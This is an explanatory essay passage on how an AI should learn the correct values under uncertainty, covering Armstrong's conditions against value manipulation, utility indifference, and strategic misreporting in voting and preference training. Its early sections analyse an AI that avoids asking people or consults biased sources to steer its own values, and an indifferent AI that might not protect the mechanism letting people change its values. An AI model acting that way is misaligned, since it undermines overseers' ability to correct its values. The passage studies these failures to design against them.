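The AI should judge each possible future by the credences that are right in that future, as Bostrom's formula requires. If it asks, it will produce either one cake or three deaths, with equal chances, so asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it asks. One mistake is to let the AI judge its future acts by its present half-and-half values. The cake is then worth 0.5 and the three deaths 1.5, so asking is worth only 1 on average, and the AI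 avoids asking.

This correction is not enough if the AI can predict the answer. Suppose it has worked out that the answer will be "cake", but its credences stay at 0.5 until it hears the answer. Asking would leave it with one cake, worth 1, while staying ignorant is still worth 1.5, so it would avoid asking. If cakes were easier to produce than deaths, it would choose to ask, even if it had to give something up to do so.

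The AI could make the same mistake with Ana and Ben. Suppose it can consult a builders' association that always supports Ana or a walking club that always supports Ben, and it becomes certain of whatever it hears. At k = 1, consulting either one has an expected utility of 10, compared with 8 for a free answer from an impartial expert who is right 80% of the time. At k = 2, consulting the club has an expected utility of 20 and consulting the association 10, so the AI consults the club, and an arbitrary scale affects what it believes as well as what it builds.

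Armstrong's first condition for preventing this is that no action may change the AI's expected credence in any utility function:

E[P(u is correct | a)] = P(u is correct), for every action a and every function u.

Consulting the club violates the condition because it would raise the AI's expected credence in Ben from 0.45 to 1. Consulting the expert doesn't violate it, because the AI's credence in Ben would rise to about 0.77 or fall to 0.17, and the average, weighted by how likely each answer is, would still be 0.45. The same rule applies to ordinary beliefs, since anyone who knows what she will rationally believe tomorrow should believe it today.

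Armstrong then found a case that this condition misses. Suppose the AI can make three of one thing but only one of the other, and will learn which is which before it acts. A reliable source is about to say that the harder thing to make is the correct one. The AI's expected credence in each remains 0.5, so the condition is met. But after hearing the source, the AI would make one of the harder thing, worth 1, whereas without hearing it the AI would make three of the easier thing, worth 1.5. It therefore avoids the source. Armstrong's full condition requires the equality to hold given any fact h:

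E[P(u is correct | h, a)] = P(u is correct | h).

If deaths are easy to cause, asking would reduce the AI's credence in deaths to 0. Under the full condition, its credence in deaths, given that they are easy to cause, must already be 0, so it gains nothing by not asking.

An AI that satisfies this condition and judges futures correctly seeks information only to make better decisions. Armstrong did not know how to build such an AI in general, and suspected the condition might be too strong to be useful, because it covers every possible fact. The first condition is easier to satisfy. It holds if the AI's actions cannot affect who is correct and the AI updates by Bayes' rule, but the programmer still has to define "correct" so that a biased club's answer does not count as proof.

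He also proposed an AI that follows one utility function at a time and is indifferent to being switched to another. When people switch the AI from u to v, it adds a constant to v that cancels the expected gain or loss from the switch. If the AI expects 10 under Ana's function and would expect 20 under Ben's, the constant is −10. This works for any k because the constant changes with the scale.

But the AI gives Ben's function no weight before the switch. It would build housing today rather than wait for an answer if waiting were even slightly worse for Ana. Armstrong acknowledged that such an AI would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now. It might also fail to protect the mechanism that lets people change its values.

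### When Ana and Ben report their own utilities

If the AI asks Ana and Ben whose utility function is correct, each can answer "mine". Even if it asks only for their utilities, both may have a reason to exaggerate.

Suppose the AI accepts the reported scales as correct. If Ben doubles his numbers, the AI acts as if k were 2 and makes the park. If Ana then doubles hers, the AI goes back to choosing housing. They can continue like this forever, because either can always report larger numbers.

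Under the range rule, doubling has no effect. But Ben can report that mixed use is worth 8 to him instead of 7. Mixed use then gets 2.2 + 3.6 = 5.8 and beats housing at 5.5, so Ben gets an option worth 7 to him instead of one worth 0. Ana can respond by reporting 0 for mixed use. Ben then cannot win, because mixed use gets only 4.5 even if he reports 10. The AI builds housing, and neither person has reported what mixed use is really worth to them.

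With Nash's bargaining formula, Ben gains by lying in the other direction. Suppose the disagreement point is the credence-weighted draw between the two favourites. If Ben reports 6.5 for mixed use, he appears to need a higher chance of it before he will agree. The chance of housing then falls from 31% to 28%, and his true expected utility rises from 4.84 to 5.03.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

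These are examples of a general result, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It applies to any rule that chooses one option from people's rankings without using chance, when people may have any rankings and at least three options can win. If nobody can ever gain by misreporting under such a rule, then one person is a dictator, and the rule always chooses that person's favourite among the options that can win. Gibbard proved this in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) as part of a more general theorem, and Mark Satterthwaite published his own proof in 1975. According to Electowiki's *Gibbard's theorem*, the general version also covers systems in which voters grade the options, so reporting numbers instead of rankings does not avoid the problem.

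Arrow's theorem helps explain why. If the choice between two options could depend on where Ben ranks a third, he would sometimes gain by misreporting that ranking. A rule that nobody can manipulate must therefore satisfy something like Arrow's independence condition, which leaves only dictatorships.

The theorem does not show that people will often lie successfully. Ben can tell that reporting 8 is enough only if he knows Ana's report and the AI's credences. And if housing and the park are the only options, neither person can gain by voting for the one they like less.

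Using chance allows a few more rules that nobody can manipulate. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that every such rule is a lottery over simpler rules, in each of which either only one person can affect the outcome or only two fixed options can win. If the rule must also never choose an option when another is better for everyone, it has to draw a person at random and follow her ranking.

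For Ana and Ben, this means the credence-weighted draw between housing and the park. Both would do better with the bargained draw between housing and mixed use, but to find it, the AI has to know how much each of them values mixed use, which gives them a reason to lie about it.

### Truthful reporting in preference training

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied labellers who try to influence the final model. ("Strategyproof" means that nobody can gain by misreporting.) They assumed that each labeller's utility is a weighted sum of known features of an answer, and showed that two existing training methods are not strategyproof. Here is one of their examples, with names added for the features:

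| | Accuracy | Friendliness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Answer B | 3/4 | 0 |

One labeller cares only about accuracy and the other only about friendliness. If both are honest, A has a total of 1 and B has 3/4, so A wins. But if the first labeller pretends to dislike friendliness as much as she likes accuracy, A's total falls to 1/2 and B wins, which raises her own utility from 1/2 to 3/4.

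In the worst case, a single strategic labeller can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad. But preventing all manipulation limits how good the model is guaranteed to be. Kleine Buening and colleagues used the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that with N labellers, a strategyproof method can guarantee at most 1/N of the best achievable average utility.

They therefore proposed a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much weight each labeller gives each feature and takes the median for each feature, with a cautious allowance for errors in the estimates. A labeller whose weight is already above the median cannot raise the median by exaggerating. The most anyone can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeller, so quadrupling the comparisons halves this limit. With enough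 labellers and data, the model also approaches the highest average utility.

These guarantees hold only if the model can produce any combination of feature values within fixed limits. That might be roughly true of accuracy and friendliness, but it is false of a plot of land where more housing means less parkland. The median is also a poor substitute for the average if a few people care far more than everyone else.

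Wojtowicz and colleagues studied ordinary preference training in which the model samples its answers from its fitted probabilities. They proved that labellers who sometimes choose the answer they like less can always gain by exaggerating the strength of their preferences. Suppose 55 labellers prefer housing, 45 prefer a park, and each picks their preferred option 90% of the time. The model then chooses housing 54% of the time. If the park's supporters instead always choose the park, the model chooses housing only 49.5% of the time.

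If all the labellers always choose what they prefer, they have nothing left to exaggerate, so they do best by answering honestly. This result assumes that utilities are weighted sums of features and that the training questions match the ones the model will face. It also fails if the developer pushes the model towards the highest score, which produces the Borda winner. With the vacant plot as an option, Ana could then change the winner from mixed use to housing by ranking the vacant plot second and mixed use level with the park.

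Wojtowicz and colleagues also found strategyproof methods other than drawing a labeller at random. For example, a developer could settle each question by a separate majority vote between two answers. Only which answer each person prefers matters, so nobody gains by exaggerating. This works if the model can answer each question independently, but votes on housing against mixed use and on mixed use against the park are not independent, because they concern the same piece of land.

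Payments can also encourage honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes schemes that pay people for truthful opinions even when nobody can check the answers. It also covers methods based on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which each person pays for the loss their report causes others. Suppose Ana and Ben both have a claim on the plot. Ana values housing at £100,000 more than the park, and Ben values the park at £200,000 more than housing. Ben gets the park and pays £100,000. If he valued the park at only £80,000 more, he could still get it by exaggerating, but he would pay more than he gained.

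Kleine Buening and colleagues think such payments are often impractical. The payments also make money the common unit, so Ben may get the park only because he is richer.
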